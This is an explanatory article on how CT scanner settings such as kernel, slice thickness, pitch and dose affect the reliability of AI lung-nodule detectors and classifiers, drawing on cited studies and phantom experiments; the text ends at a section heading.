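# How CT acquisition settings affect the reliability of AI lung-nodule classifiers

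## CT scan settings, nodule software and the ways it can fail

Lung nodules are small spots in the lung, up to 3 cm across, that show up on computed tomography (CT) scans. About one in twenty is cancer, according to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary-care doctors. Hospitals can now buy software that finds these spots, measures them and rates how dangerous they look. The software works from the image's pixels, which depend on the scanner settings as well as the patient. Changing the settings can therefore change the software's results for a nodule even when the nodule has not changed.

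Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, describe a 69-year-old woman who had one low-dose scan in a screening programme in Tianjin. Two radiologists judged a nodule against a fissure in her left lower lobe to be solid. The researchers produced several sets of images from that scan and ran the same commercial software on each. The software found the nodule every time, but its classification varied. It also typed the nodule as solid on images computed with a medium-soft filter, but as calcified with a sharp filter and as nonsolid (a faint haze without a dense part) with a soft filter and thicker slices.

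Those labels lead to different follow-up. Lung-RADS is the American College of Radiology's (ACR) scheme for turning screening findings into a next step. Under ACR's *Lung RADS 2022* (2022), the version still in use, a patient with an 8 mm solid nodule has another scan after 3 months. If the nodule is nonsolid or has a benign pattern of calcification, the next scan is the ordinary yearly one. Mislabeling a solid cancer as either of these therefore delays the next scan by nine months.

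The settings used to compute CT images can also affect risk scores. *Exploring the impact of acquisition and reconstruction parameters* (2024) describes a test of Sybil, a model that uses a whole scan to estimate a person's lung cancer risk for up to six years. The researchers computed images from each of 169 scans in six ways, and the predicted risks varied with both the filter and the slice thickness.

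### From X-ray beam to image

In a CT scanner, an X-ray tube mounted on a ring circles the patient while detectors on the far side measure how much radiation gets through. A computer uses these measurements to calculate how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, expressed in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. In a spiral scan, the table slides through the ring while the tube keeps turning, so the beam traces a helix around the chest and the patient needs to hold only one breath. In the first patient scan, in 1971, half a turn took five minutes, as McCollough and Rajiah (2023) recount in *Milestones in CT*. Scanners can now complete a full turn in 0.24 seconds.

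Some settings take effect while the beam is on, and nobody can undo them afterwards. Tube voltage, in kilovolts (kV), sets the energy of the X-rays. Tube current, in milliamperes (mA), sets how many of them the tube emits: more current means less noise, the random speckle in the image, and more radiation dose. Rotation time is the length of one turn. Spiral pitch is the distance the table moves in one rotation divided by the width of the X-ray beam, so a high pitch spreads the same X-rays over more of the body. Current, rotation time and pitch combine into one measure of exposure per position along the body:

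effective mAs = tube current × rotation time ÷ pitch

*Lung Cancer Screening CT Protocols* (2023), published by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), gives sample settings for many scanners. On the Fujifilm Scenaria, the table moves 33.13 mm per rotation and the beam is 40 mm wide, which gives a pitch of 0.83. A current of 50 mA and a rotation time of 0.5 seconds give 25 mAs, and dividing by the pitch gives 30 effective mAs. At a pitch of 1.31, which AAPM lists for some other Fujifilm models, the same current and rotation time would give only 19 effective mAs.

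Scanners often set the tube current through automatic exposure control, which adjusts it for the patient's size to meet a target image quality. Two patients scanned with the same protocol can therefore receive quite different exposures.

The other settings control reconstruction, the computation that turns the raw measurements into images. A technologist can run it several times on one scan. Slice thickness is the depth of tissue, in millimetres, that the computer averages into one image. Thicker slices are less noisy, by an amount that simple physics predicts, but they average a small nodule with the lung around it, which reduces its contrast. This is called the partial volume effect. The reconstruction interval is the distance between the centres of neighbouring images, so 1 mm slices spaced 0.5 mm apart overlap by half. The reconstruction kernel is the filter from the Tianjin case. A sharp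 kernel shows edges and noise, while a soft one smooths both. The last setting is the reconstruction method. Filtered back projection computes the image in a single pass, while iterative methods refine it in repeated steps that also suppress noise.

| | Low-dose screening | Routine chest CT |
|---|---|---|
| Tube voltage | 120 kV | 100–120 kV |
| Current × time | about 25 mAs | 100–350 mAs |
| Slice thickness | 1 mm preferred, 2.5 mm at most | 3–8 mm, sometimes with thin slices as well |
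| Scanner's dose index | 3 mGy at most | reference value 21 mGy |
| Effective dose to the body | about 1–1.6 mSv | about 7 mSv |

The screening exposure comes from *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques in mitigating differences in CT*, where it gave a dose index of about 2 mGy, and the screening limits come from AAPM. The routine voltage and exposure come from a single hospital study, *An artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system for the prediction of benignity and malignancy*, so other hospitals may well use values outside that range. The reference value comes from the ACR's accreditation rules, which allow slices of up to 5 mm for routine chest CT. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer* (Chiu, Chao and Chen, 2022) gives 7 mSv for a conventional chest scan and 1.6 mSv for a low-dose one, while AAPM's protocols set a target of 1 mSv or less.

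A single hospital can run both kinds of protocol on the same machines, as Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) does. *CT Chest WO* (2025), OHSU's routine protocol, specifies 3 mm slices every 1.5 mm, while its *CT Lung Screening* (2025) specifies 1 mm slices every 0.5 mm. On the hospital's Canon scanner, the screening protocol permits twice as much noise, with a standard deviation of 25 rather than 12.5. If a patient's nodule is found at screening and the patient later has a routine scan there, the software will receive two rather different images, even if neither protocol has changed.

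Scanners write many of these settings into the DICOM header, the text fields stored with each image, but the header is an imperfect guide. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, found the same kernel label, "STANDARD", on images from filtered back projection and from iterative reconstruction. Some researchers therefore examine the image itself, for instance by rating its quality with a single number.

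### What nodule software does

Nodule software does up to four jobs: it detects nodules, measures their diameter or volume, sorts them by type, and rates how likely they are to be malignant. The types are solid, part-solid (a dense core within a haze), nonsolid and calcified. Type matters because part-solid nodules are substantially more likely to be cancerous than solid ones, and certain patterns of calcification are a sign that a nodule is harmless.

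A nodule detector finds and marks nodules without judging whether they are malignant, and many detectors also measure them. A nodule classifier assigns a nodule a type or a malignancy risk. Most research on scan settings has tested detectors, and Mao and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how kernel or slice thickness affects typing. The detector results can't be assumed to apply to classifiers, since the Tianjin software detected the woman's nodule on every set of images but classified it as three different types.

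That product, AVIEW LCS, contains both kinds of software. Deep networks find candidate nodules and then discard false ones. A segmentation step outlines the nodule, using fixed density cut-offs of −450 and −200 HU to find the solid part. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, then picks the type from five numerical features of the nodule's density and texture. A kernel affects these features because it changes density at edges and fine texture, so it seems plausible that typing would suffer first, although the study did not isolate the cause.

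Such numerical features are called radiomics. An engineer defines each one in advance with a formula that measures, for example, average density or the coarseness of the texture, and a fairly simple model learns which combinations go with which diagnosis. The features can be very sensitive to slice thickness. *Deep learning–based CT slice synthesis improves radiomic feature reproducibility and discriminative performance* compared 1,080 of them on 1 mm and 5 mm slices, and only 10 met its threshold for reproducibility, a concordance of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical values.

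A deep network has many layers of adjustable filters, which training tunes until the output matches the labels. It therefore doesn't depend on a fixed list of features with hand-written formulas, but it may still learn the look of the scans it trained on. Some networks score a single nodule that a reader or a detector has marked. Sybil takes in the entire scan and returns one risk for the person, so it is not strictly a nodule classifier, though nodules presumably drive much of its score. *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction* (2025) discusses both designs and warns that models trained only on low-dose screening scans may not carry over to diagnostic or contrast-enhanced CT.

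A few public datasets recur throughout this research. LIDC-IDRI contains 1,018 screening and diagnostic chest scans with annotated nodules. *Improved Consistency of Lung Nodule Categorization in CT Scans* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 83 of the scans have slices of 1 mm or less. LUNA16, a benchmark for nodule detectors, has 888 scans and 1,186 labelled nodules, and both AVIEW's detector and Soliman's were trained on it. NLST, the National Lung Screening Trial, showed that low-dose CT screening cut lung cancer deaths by 20% compared with chest X-rays, and Sybil was trained on its scans. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) describes LUNA25, a subset of NLST with 555 biopsy-confirmed malignant nodules and 5,608 benign ones that stayed stable for two years.

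### Counting the errors

Mao and colleagues counted how often the software correctly judged whether each of 300 scans contained a solid or part-solid nodule of at least 30 mm³, large enough to affect follow-up under their protocol. They used the consensus of two radiologists as the reference standard. A scan counts as correct even if the software marked a different nodule from the one the radiologists identified. The two columns differ only in the kernel. The counts don't measure malignancy, because the researchers had no biopsy results.

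| | Medium-soft kernel | Sharp kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule present, software reports one (true positive) | 86 | 35 |
| Nodule present, software reports none (false negative) | 25 | 76 |
| No nodule, software reports one (false positive) | 24 | 17 |
| No nodule, software reports none (true negative) | 165 | 172 |
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Specificity | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Failure rate, all errors per scan | 16.3% | 31.0% |

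Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the software catches, here 86 of 111. Specificity is the share of clear scans that it leaves unflagged, here 165 of 189. The failure rate is the share of all cases that it gets wrong, which is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error. For example, in 58 of the 76 misses with the sharp kernel, the software found the nodule but classified it as calcified and discarded it. A study of detection alone would have counted those 58 as successes.

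The failure rate also depends on how common the condition is. If p is the share of cases that have it, then

failure rate = p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

In Tianjin p was 37%. If it had been 5%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the failure rate would have been 13.2% with the medium-soft kernel and 12.0% with the sharp kernel. The sharp kernel would have the lower rate despite missing three times as many nodules, because nearly all the scans would be clear and it produces slightly fewer false alarms (a difference that could be chance). For a malignancy classifier, p is the share of nodules that are malignant. It is about 5% among nodules in general and 9% in LUNA25, and it would be far higher among patients already booked for surgery. Failure rates from such different groups can't be compared directly.

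A malignancy classifier's failure rate also depends on the threshold, the score above which a nodule counts as suspicious. Doctors often treat a risk below 5% as low and one above 65% as high. In an invented example of 100 nodules, 10 of them malignant, a classifier with a 5% threshold catches 9 cancers and raises 30 false alarms, making 31 errors. With a 65% threshold, it catches 5 cancers and raises 3 false alarms, making 8 errors. The higher threshold cuts the failure rate by about three quarters, but four more cancers go unrecognised. The threshold also determines whether a change in scan settings changes how a nodule is classified. A score that falls from 6% to 4% crosses the 5% threshold, while one that rises from 30% to 40% crosses neither threshold.

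Detectors need a slightly different measure because they can place several wrong marks on one scan. Researchers usually report sensitivity at a given number of false positives per scan. The best entry in the LUNA16 challenge reached 97.2% sensitivity at one false positive per scan, according to Chiu and colleagues.

Many studies of classifiers report the AUC so that they don't have to choose a threshold. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malignant nodule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new protocol halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but many cancers would fall below an unchanged threshold. Calibration, the match between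 scores and real frequencies, would also get worse. When a classifier is well calibrated, about 20% of the nodules it scores at 20% are malignant.

This helps reconcile two findings about Sybil that look contradictory. In *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction*, Simon, Mikhael and colleagues (2024) compared 1,288 pairs of image sets with 2 mm and 5 mm slices, found one-year AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99, and called the model robust. The study with 169 scans found that individual scores shifted. The AUC can stay nearly the same while individual scores change, and a patient near a threshold has more reason to care about the score.

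### The 6 mm and 8 mm cut-offs

A nodule's measured diameter helps determine when the patient is next scanned. For a solid nodule at a first screening scan, Lung-RADS sets the next scan at 12 months if the mean diameter is under 6 mm, at 6 months from 6 mm to just under 8 mm, and at 3 months from 8 mm to just under 15 mm. For nodules found by chance on other scans, doctors use the Fleischner Society's 2017 guidelines, which also have cut-offs at 6 and 8 mm. Under these guidelines, a single solid nodule of 6 to 8 mm needs a repeat scan after 6 to 12 months, and a smaller one needs a repeat scan only if the patient or the nodule has risk factors.

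A nodule that measures 5.9 mm on one set of images and 6.2 mm on another gets two different recommendations, because the recommendation changes at 6 mm. Soliman ran a nodule detector that also measures diameter on pairs of NLST images that differed only in kernel. The diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average, and 8 of 155 nodules crossed the 6 mm or 8 mm threshold. In a larger set, 12% of the nodules between 6 and 10 mm crossed a threshold, and none above 10 mm did. Nodules crossed in both directions, so some patients would come back too early and others too late.

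The same measurement error is a larger percentage of a nodule's volume than of its diameter, because volume grows with the cube of the diameter. An increase from 5.9 to 6.2 mm adds 5% to the diameter and 16% to the volume. Lung-RADS treats 113 mm³ as equivalent to 6 mm and 268 mm³ as equivalent to 8 mm, which are the volumes of spheres with those diameters. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging nevertheless prefers volume, and *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe* explains how the society accounted for measurement error when choosing its growth thresholds.

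Lung-RADS defines growth as an increase of more than 1.5 mm within 12 months, to allow for measurement error. A shift of 0.3 mm is far too small to count. But a nodule that crosses a size threshold moves to the new category even if it does not meet the definition of growth, so the patient with the 6.2 mm reading comes back in 6 months instead of 12.

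## What imaging physics predicts for each setting

Most of the noise in a CT image comes from random variation in the number of X-rays that reach the detector. If a detector element receives N X-rays on average, the count has a standard deviation of √N. The relative error is therefore 1/√N, which is 1% for 10,000 X-rays and 2% for 2,500. The scanner uses the logarithm of each count to calculate how much the body absorbed, which turns the relative error into noise in Hounsfield units.

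The number of X-rays behind each point in the image is proportional to the effective mAs. It is also proportional to slice thickness, because a slice twice as thick draws on twice as many X-rays. With filtered back projection, therefore,

noise = k ÷ √(effective mAs × slice thickness)

where k depends on the patient, the tube voltage, the kernel and the scanner.

For example, a tube current of 200 mA and a rotation time of 0.5 seconds give 100 mAs. That is 100 effective mAs at a pitch of 1.0 and 67 at a pitch of 1.5. The higher pitch therefore raises the noise by about 22% (√(100/67) ≈ 1.22) if nothing else changes. The table applies the same reasoning to other settings. The first row matches a worked example in *Reducing Radiation Dose in Body CT* (Maldjian and Goldman, 2013). The last two use relationships from a textbook chapter, *CT Parameters that Influence the Radiation Dose* (Nagel,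 2007).

| Change, with everything else fixed | Effect on noise |
|---|---|
| Half the tube current | 41% more |
| Pitch of 1.5 instead of 1.0 | 22% more |
| 1.25 mm slices instead of 5 mm | twice as much |
| 100 kV instead of 120 kV | about 38% more |
| 4 cm more tissue in the beam's path | 41% more |

The effects of effective mAs and slice thickness on noise multiply. A routine scan at 150 effective mAs with 5 mm slices uses 30 times as many X-rays per image point as a screening scan at 25 effective mAs with 1 mm slices, so the screening images should have about 5.5 times the noise. Real differences are usually smaller because many hospitals reconstruct low-dose scans with methods that suppress noise.

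Automatic exposure control offsets the effect of patient size, but manufacturers have not all aimed for the same result. In 2007, according to Nagel, systems from General Electric (GE) and Toshiba were designed to hold noise constant. Those from Philips and Siemens doubled the exposure for every 8 cm of extra diameter, although constant noise would need a doubling every 4 cm. With that adjustment, images of a patient 8 cm larger than average would have 41% more noise. The adjustment was gentler because larger patients have more fat around their organs, which makes the organs easier to tell apart but does not help in finding a nodule surrounded by lung.

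Exposure settings are also hard to compare across scanners. Nagel reports that the same mAs can produce doses that differ by up to a factor of six between scanner models. Two hospitals that both use 50 mAs may therefore produce quite different images. The scanner's dose index is a better basis for comparison. At very low doses the formula becomes less reliable, because the detector's electronics add noise that does not depend on the number of X-rays.

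### Pitch

Successive turns of the beam overlap when the pitch is below 1 and leave gaps when it is above 1. The computer has to fill these gaps from neighbouring measurements.

Even without gaps, the computer has to interpolate, because the table moves while the tube turns. For any slice position, the scanner measures only a few angles exactly there and the rest from slightly above or below. Older scanners with a single detector row used the two nearest measurements for each angle. At a higher pitch these were further apart, so the image drew on tissue from further away. Physicists describe this with the slice profile, a curve showing how much tissue at each distance from the slice's centre contributes to the image. Flohr, Schaller and colleagues (2005) calculate in *Multi–Detector Row CT Systems and Image-Reconstruction Techniques* that at a pitch of 2 a nominal 5 mm slice had an effective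 thickness of 6.4 mm. Noise did not change with pitch, because the computer still used two measurements per angle.

Most scanners with many detector rows instead use every measurement within a chosen distance of the slice, a method called z-filtering. The slice profile then keeps its width at any pitch up to about 2, but raising the pitch leaves fewer measurements to average, so noise rises as the formula predicts. Some early multi-row scanners kept the older interpolation, and on those a 1.25 mm slice widened to 1.5 or 1.6 mm at high pitch.

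Pitch can have a large effect on noise. The GE scanner in *Evaluation of techniques for slice sensitivity profile measurement and analysis* offers pitches of 0.516, 0.984 and 1.375 with its 40 mm beam. At a fixed tube current, the highest pitch would give 63% more noise than the lowest.

Many scanners prevent this by raising the current. The operator chooses an effective mAs, and the scanner calculates the tube current needed at the chosen pitch. In the example above, keeping 100 effective mAs at a pitch of 1.5 takes 300 mA instead of 200. According to Nagel, Philips and Siemens scanners made this adjustment automatically in 2007, while GE and Toshiba scanners did not. Maldjian and Goldman wrote in 2013 that scanners with automatic exposure control compensate for pitch. *Optimization in Computed Tomography (CT)*, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, also describes the function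 as present on most systems.

When the scanner raises the tube current to compensate for a higher pitch, pitch barely changes noise or dose. *A review on chest CT scanning parameters implemented in COVID-19 patients* cites dose measurements from scanners with and without this compensation. On a single-row scanner without it, the dose fell from 12.72 to 3.62 mGy as pitch rose from 0.5 to 2. On a multi-row scanner with it, the dose stayed at about 10 mGy across a fourfold range of pitch. Compensation can still fail if the tube cannot supply the extra current, which is more likely with a large patient and a fast scan than with low-dose screening.

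This complicates any study that looks for a link between settings and software errors. A scan at 300 mA and a pitch of 1.5 has the same exposure as one at 200 mA and a pitch of 1.0, but researchers who looked only at tube current would think the first had the higher dose. If they looked only at pitch, they could find no effect because the scanners had compensated for it. Using effective mAs avoids both problems if the researchers know whether the recorded figure has already been divided by pitch.

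Compensation does not reduce spiral artefacts, which are bright and dark streaks, shaped like windmill blades, around dense objects such as ribs. They seem to rotate as a reader scrolls through the images. Interpolation causes them, and they get worse as pitch rises, but they also depend on the width of the detector rows. In 3 mm images of a model chest, Flohr and colleagues found fewer artefacts at the ribs with 1 mm rows at a pitch of 1.75 than with 2.5 mm rows at a pitch of 0.75, so the narrower rows more than made up for the higher pitch. Artefacts are weakest when the slices are thick relative to the rows. A streak that crosses a nodule near the chest wall could change its apparent density or outline, and this could not be predicted from the noise formula or the recorded effective mAs.

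A high pitch helps when the patient moves. With a 40 mm beam and a half-second rotation, scanning 30 cm of chest takes 3.75 seconds at a pitch of 1.0 and 2.5 seconds at 1.5. A breathless patient can hold still more easily for a shorter scan. Each point also spends less time in the beam, about 0.33 seconds instead of 0.5, which should reduce the blurring of nodules close to the beating heart. The effect on measurement may be small, however. *Increased Scan Speed and Pitch on Ultra-Low-Dose Chest CT* cites two earlier studies in which software measured the volume of solid nodules equally well at high and standard pitch.

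### Slice thickness and a 4 mm nodule

The partial volume effect can more than halve the contrast of a small solid nodule in thick slices. Along a line through the centre of a 4 mm nodule, perpendicular to the slices, a 1.25 mm slice near the middle contains only nodule, so the nodule appears at full contrast. A 5 mm slice centred on the nodule contains 4 mm of nodule and 1 mm of lung along that line, which gives 80% of full contrast. If the boundary between two 5 mm slices runs through the nodule's centre, each slice contains 2 mm of nodule and 3 mm of lung, and contrast falls to 40%.

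| | Contrast | Noise | Contrast ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 mm slice | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 mm slice, nodule centred | 80% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 mm slices, nodule split between two | 40% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The noise column comes from the formula, which gives a slice four times as thick half the noise. Whether the thick slice makes the nodule easier or harder to see therefore depends on where the nodule lies. In general, the contrast-to-noise ratio for a centred nodule is highest when the slice is as thick as the nodule. Beyond that point, contrast is inversely proportional to thickness, while noise is inversely proportional only to its square root. Nagel illustrates this with a liver lesion of about 3 mm, which became steadily harder to see as slice thickness rose from 3 to 10 mm, even though the images became less noisy.

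These ratios apply to someone looking at a single image. The 4 mm nodule appears in about three neighbouring 1.25 mm slices, and software that analyses the scan in three dimensions can combine them, so in principle it could recover much of the noise advantage of thick slices from thin ones. It could not recover the detail of thin slices from thick ones, because averaging has discarded it.

Loss of contrast can affect the classification of a nodule more than its detection. Suppose the surrounding lung measures −850 HU and the nodule 50 HU, a difference of 900 HU. At 80% contrast the nodule would measure −130 HU, and at 40% it would measure −490 HU, which is below both of AVIEW's cut-offs for solid tissue (−450 and −200 HU). At 40% contrast the nodule would still stand out from the lung by 360 HU, but the software could well classify it as nonsolid. A similar loss of contrast may have contributed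 to the nonsolid label in the Tianjin case, where the images had thicker slices and a softer kernel.

Overlapping slices make a nodule's contrast depend less on where it happens to lie relative to the slices. If the computer produces a 5 mm slice every 2.5 mm, the nodule's centre is never more than 1.25 mm from the centre of a slice, and contrast along the central line never falls below 65%. The reconstruction interval does not affect the noise in each image. *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* (2026) examines whether a nodule's position relative to the slices affects a neural-network detector.

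### Kernels and newer reconstruction methods

Projecting the raw measurements straight back across the image blurs it, so filtered back projection boosts fine detail first. The kernel sets how far this boost extends toward the finest detail. Noise also contains a lot of fine detail, so a sharp kernel amplifies it along with the edges of nodules and vessels. The noise formula still holds for any one kernel, but each kernel has its own value of k.

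Kernels also change the texture of the noise. The noise power spectrum measures how much of the noise is fine-grained and how much is coarse. Two images can have the same standard deviation in HU while one has a fine grain and the other has blotches about as large as a small nodule. The blotches are more likely than the fine grain to hide a nodule or be mistaken for one. A sharp kernel can also overshoot at edges, making the rim of a dense object too bright. This is one plausible reason the Tianjin software labelled solid nodules as calcified. Soliman found that the kernel mainly disturbed a detector's measurements of nodules.

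Filtered back projection is linear, meaning that it applies the same arithmetic to every scan regardless of content. Halving the exposure therefore raises noise by the same 41% everywhere in the image. Iterative methods are nonlinear and use a model of the noise. They may smooth flat regions heavily while preserving strong edges, and may smooth more when the data are noisier. Lowering the exposure can then have little effect on measured noise but remove faint or fine detail.

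D'hondt, Franck and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality*, describe the images from iterative methods as blotchy, waxy or plastic-looking, and attribute this to a shift in the noise power spectrum. Deep-learning reconstruction, a newer alternative, uses a trained neural network to produce a clean image from low-dose data. Its makers aim for the natural texture of filtered back projection with much less noise. D'hondt and colleagues note that how these networks achieve this is not fully known, so no simple formula predicts how their output will change with dose. In the study's measurements, the effect of dose on errors in nodule volume depended on the kernel.

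For both methods, the standard deviation in a uniform patch of the image becomes a poor measure of how well a nodule has been preserved. Smoothing can lower the standard deviation while also making a faint nonsolid nodule nearby even fainter. Comparing hospitals by their measured noise is therefore reasonable only if they use similar reconstruction methods.

### The detectability index

Noise, blur and contrast affect whether a nodule is visible, and physicists combine them in the detectability index, d′. An imagined observer scores each image by how closely it matches a template of the lesion. The index is the difference between the average scores with and without the lesion, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, d′ can be converted to an AUC. A d′ of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5, 1 gives 0.76, and 2 gives 0.92.

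One widely used version is

d′² = [∬ |W|² × MTF² du dv]² ÷ ∬ |W|² × MTF² × NPS du dv

Here u and v are spatial frequencies, which measure how fine a detail is in each direction of the image. W is the lesion's size and contrast expressed in those frequencies. MTF, the modulation transfer function, is the fraction of contrast that remains after blurring at each frequency, and NPS, the noise power spectrum, is the noise power at each frequency. Only noise at frequencies the lesion contains lowers d′. With filtered back projection, a fourfold increase in exposure cuts the NPS to a quarter and so doubles d′.

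Zou, Fenwick and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *Task-Based CT Protocol Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning and Virtual Imaging Trials*, a simulation study of 63 patients. Each patient was a detailed computer model of a body with lesions in the liver, not the lungs. A CT scanner simulator produced the raw data, and the researchers reconstructed images with filtered back projection. They studied 468 combinations of tube voltage, exposure, kernel, slice thickness and pixel size. To calculate d′, they assumed a spherical lesion 4.2 mm across with a contrast of 43.8 HU.

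Cutting the exposure from 150 to 25 mAs lowered d′ by 60% on average, close to the 59% predicted by the square-root rule, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points between patients. The agreement is reassuring but not independent evidence, since the simulated scanner follows the same counting statistics as the rule, and Zou and colleagues present it as an internal check. Doubling the pixel size from 0.5 to 1 mm lowered d′ by 34%, and changing from a fairly smooth kernel to the sharpest basic one lowered it by 32%. For one simulated patient, d′ ranged from 0.06 (near guessing) with the worst settings to 3.68 (near certainty) with the best.

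Slice thickness had a smaller effect, but the trial compared only 0.5 and 1 mm slices. Both are far thinner than the lesion, and the calculation used a fixed lesion contrast, so it could not capture the partial volume effect. The result does not suggest that a hospital can safely switch from 1 mm to 5 mm slices. The trial also left out pitch, automatic exposure control, and iterative and deep-learning reconstruction.

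The large effect of exposure doesn't carry over directly to the lung either, because d′ is proportional to contrast. A solid nodule can differ from the surrounding lung by 900 HU, about 20 times the contrast of the simulated liver lesion. If the liver lesion's d′ falls by 60%, from 2 to 0.8, its AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.71. For a solid lung nodule with the same size, blur and noise, d′ would fall from about 40 to 16, and the AUC would stay indistinguishable from 1. For a nonsolid nodule with 200 HU of contrast, d′ would fall from about 9 to 3.7. The nodule would still be easy to detect, but with much less margin if a sharper kernel or a larger patient lowered d′ further.

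Lower exposure should therefore rarely hide a solid nodule, whereas thick slices could hide one by removing its contrast. The results in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) fit this prediction. Simulated cuts to a half and a quarter of the dose lowered a neural-network detector's sensitivity by 3 to 4 percentage points, while 5 mm slices lowered it by 19.

### Model observers and neural networks

The imaginary reader behind d′, called a model observer, has an easier task than a nodule detector because it is given the lesion's size, shape and position and only has to decide whether the lesion is there. A detector has to search the whole lung, where a vessel seen end-on can look just like a small nodule, even at a higher dose. Zou and colleagues measured noise in patches of soft tissue after subtracting gradual changes in brightness, so their index takes little account of confusing anatomy.

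For the same reason, d′ is not an upper limit on what software can do. Physicists can calculate that limit with an ideal observer, which uses the image data as well as possible. The formula above describes a simpler observer, intended to reflect how well a human reader would detect the lesion. A neural network could do better than this observer by using noise texture or combining slices. It could also do much worse if its training scans looked different. Soliman traced a detector's missed nodules mainly to noise, although most solid nodules should have more than enough contrast to be detected. Networks may therefore be more sensitive to noise than the physics alone would suggest.

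For an observer that classifies nodules as smooth or spiculated (having fine spikes that radiate from the edge, a warning sign of cancer), W would have to represent the difference between the two types. Two such nodules might have the same size and density and differ only in fine detail at the margin, in which case blur and slice thickness would matter more than they do for detection. A soft kernel, which helped Zou and colleagues' observer detect faint lesions, could remove the detail that a classifier needs.

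Even a calculation designed for classification could mispredict how a particular product performs. In Tianjin, a sharp kernel led the software to mistake many solid nodules for calcified ones, although a sharp kernel preserves more of a nodule's edge and so might be expected to help identify its type. The images probably still contained enough information to classify many of these nodules correctly.

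Researchers could test how well d′ applies to a given product by reaching the same value in two ways, such as a low exposure with a soft kernel and a higher exposure with a sharper one. If the product fails equally often on both sets of images, d′ may be a useful summary of image quality for that product and task. If the failure rates differ, the product depends on some image property that d′ leaves out, and a hospital would need to test its own combination of settings directly.

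## Phantom experiments with nodules of known size

A phantom is a manufactured body model with artificial nodules of known size and density. Researchers scan it on a hospital scanner, run the software on the images and count the nodules it finds. They know where every nodule is, so they don't depend on radiologists' opinions. Radiation can't harm a phantom, so they can scan it dozens of times, changing one setting at a time. The images also include effects that the noise formula leaves out, such as noise from the detector's electronics and the behaviour of iterative reconstruction.

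Most of these experiments use LUNGMAN, a life-sized male chest from the Japanese company Kyoto Kagaku. *Assessing the effect of scanning parameter on the size and density* describes an 18 kg model with a removable heart, windpipe and lung vessels, whose materials absorb X-rays about as strongly as human tissue. The nodules are smooth spheres. Solid ones usually measure 100 HU, and ground-glass (nonsolid) ones −630 or −800 HU. In a lung of −900 HU, their contrasts are 1,000, 270 and 100 HU respectively.

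Unlike phantoms, patients breathe, and their lungs contain scars and inflammation that software can mistake for nodules. Real nodules also have irregular edges and uneven density. Detection rates are therefore probably higher in phantoms than in patients, and false-positive counts lower, although a large difference between two settings may well appear in patients too. An artificial sphere is neither benign nor malignant, so a phantom can't show how often a malignancy classifier is wrong. Nearly all the experiments tested detectors, and a failure usually means that the detector missed a nodule.

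### Tube voltage and current

In one of the larger experiments, published in 2022, radiologists in Bern placed 329 nodules, 5 to 12 mm across, in 68 phantom set-ups and scanned them with nine combinations of tube voltage and current. Of the nodules, 179 were solid and 150 were ground-glass. The lowest-dose setting at which a commercial deep-learning detector performed without loss was 80 kV and 50 mAs, where it found 97.9% of the nodules and made 1.9 false marks per scan. The scanner's dose index at that setting was 1.2 mGy, less than half of the AAPM's limit for screening.

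The Bern team then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of detection while the others stay fixed. Voltage and current had the largest effects, while nodule size and density had no significant effect. The effect of voltage is hard to interpret because lowering the voltage at a fixed current also lowers the dose.

Yao et al. (2024) separated the effects of voltage and dose by adjusting the current so that scans at 70 and 100 kV gave nearly the same dose. They scanned 12 nodules at about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 mSv and ran a commercial detector from the Chinese company Yitu. The two voltages gave almost identical detection rates at each dose, with 59% and 58% at the lowest dose and 75% for both at the highest. This suggests that a lower voltage impairs detection mainly by reducing the dose, at least for that detector.

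Wen, Pan and colleagues (2021) concluded in *To explore the effect of CT scan dose* that dose did not matter. They scanned 15 nodules at 50 combinations of voltage and exposure, from 140 kV and 200 mAs down to 70 kV and 20 mAs, and tested detectors from three companies. Neither voltage nor exposure significantly changed any detector's overall detection rate. However, with only 15 nodules per setting, a detector could have missed three more at one setting than at another without the difference being significant. All three detectors found a smaller share of the faintest nodules at 70 kV than at 140 kV: 33% against 40%, 49% against 62%, and 60% against 76%.

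Repeated scans of the same nodules also add less information than the totals suggest. One of the three detectors found exactly two thirds of the 12 mm nodules at every voltage. There were three nodules of that size, so it probably missed the same one each time. The cause could have been that nodule's density, its position in the chest or both, and more scans of the same arrangement would not show which.

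*Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* (Katase, Ichinose and colleagues, 2022) also reports no apparent effect of noise on detection. A detector developed with Fujifilm found 24 of 25 nodules at each of four noise levels, with standard deviations from 10 to 25 HU. The developers had added artificial noise to its training images, which may have helped. Japanese guidelines recommend 10 to 12 HU for diagnostic chest scans and 20 to 25 HU for screening, so the experiment did not go beyond the noise of ordinary screening. Finding 24 of 25 nodules is also compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%.

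### Ultra-low doses

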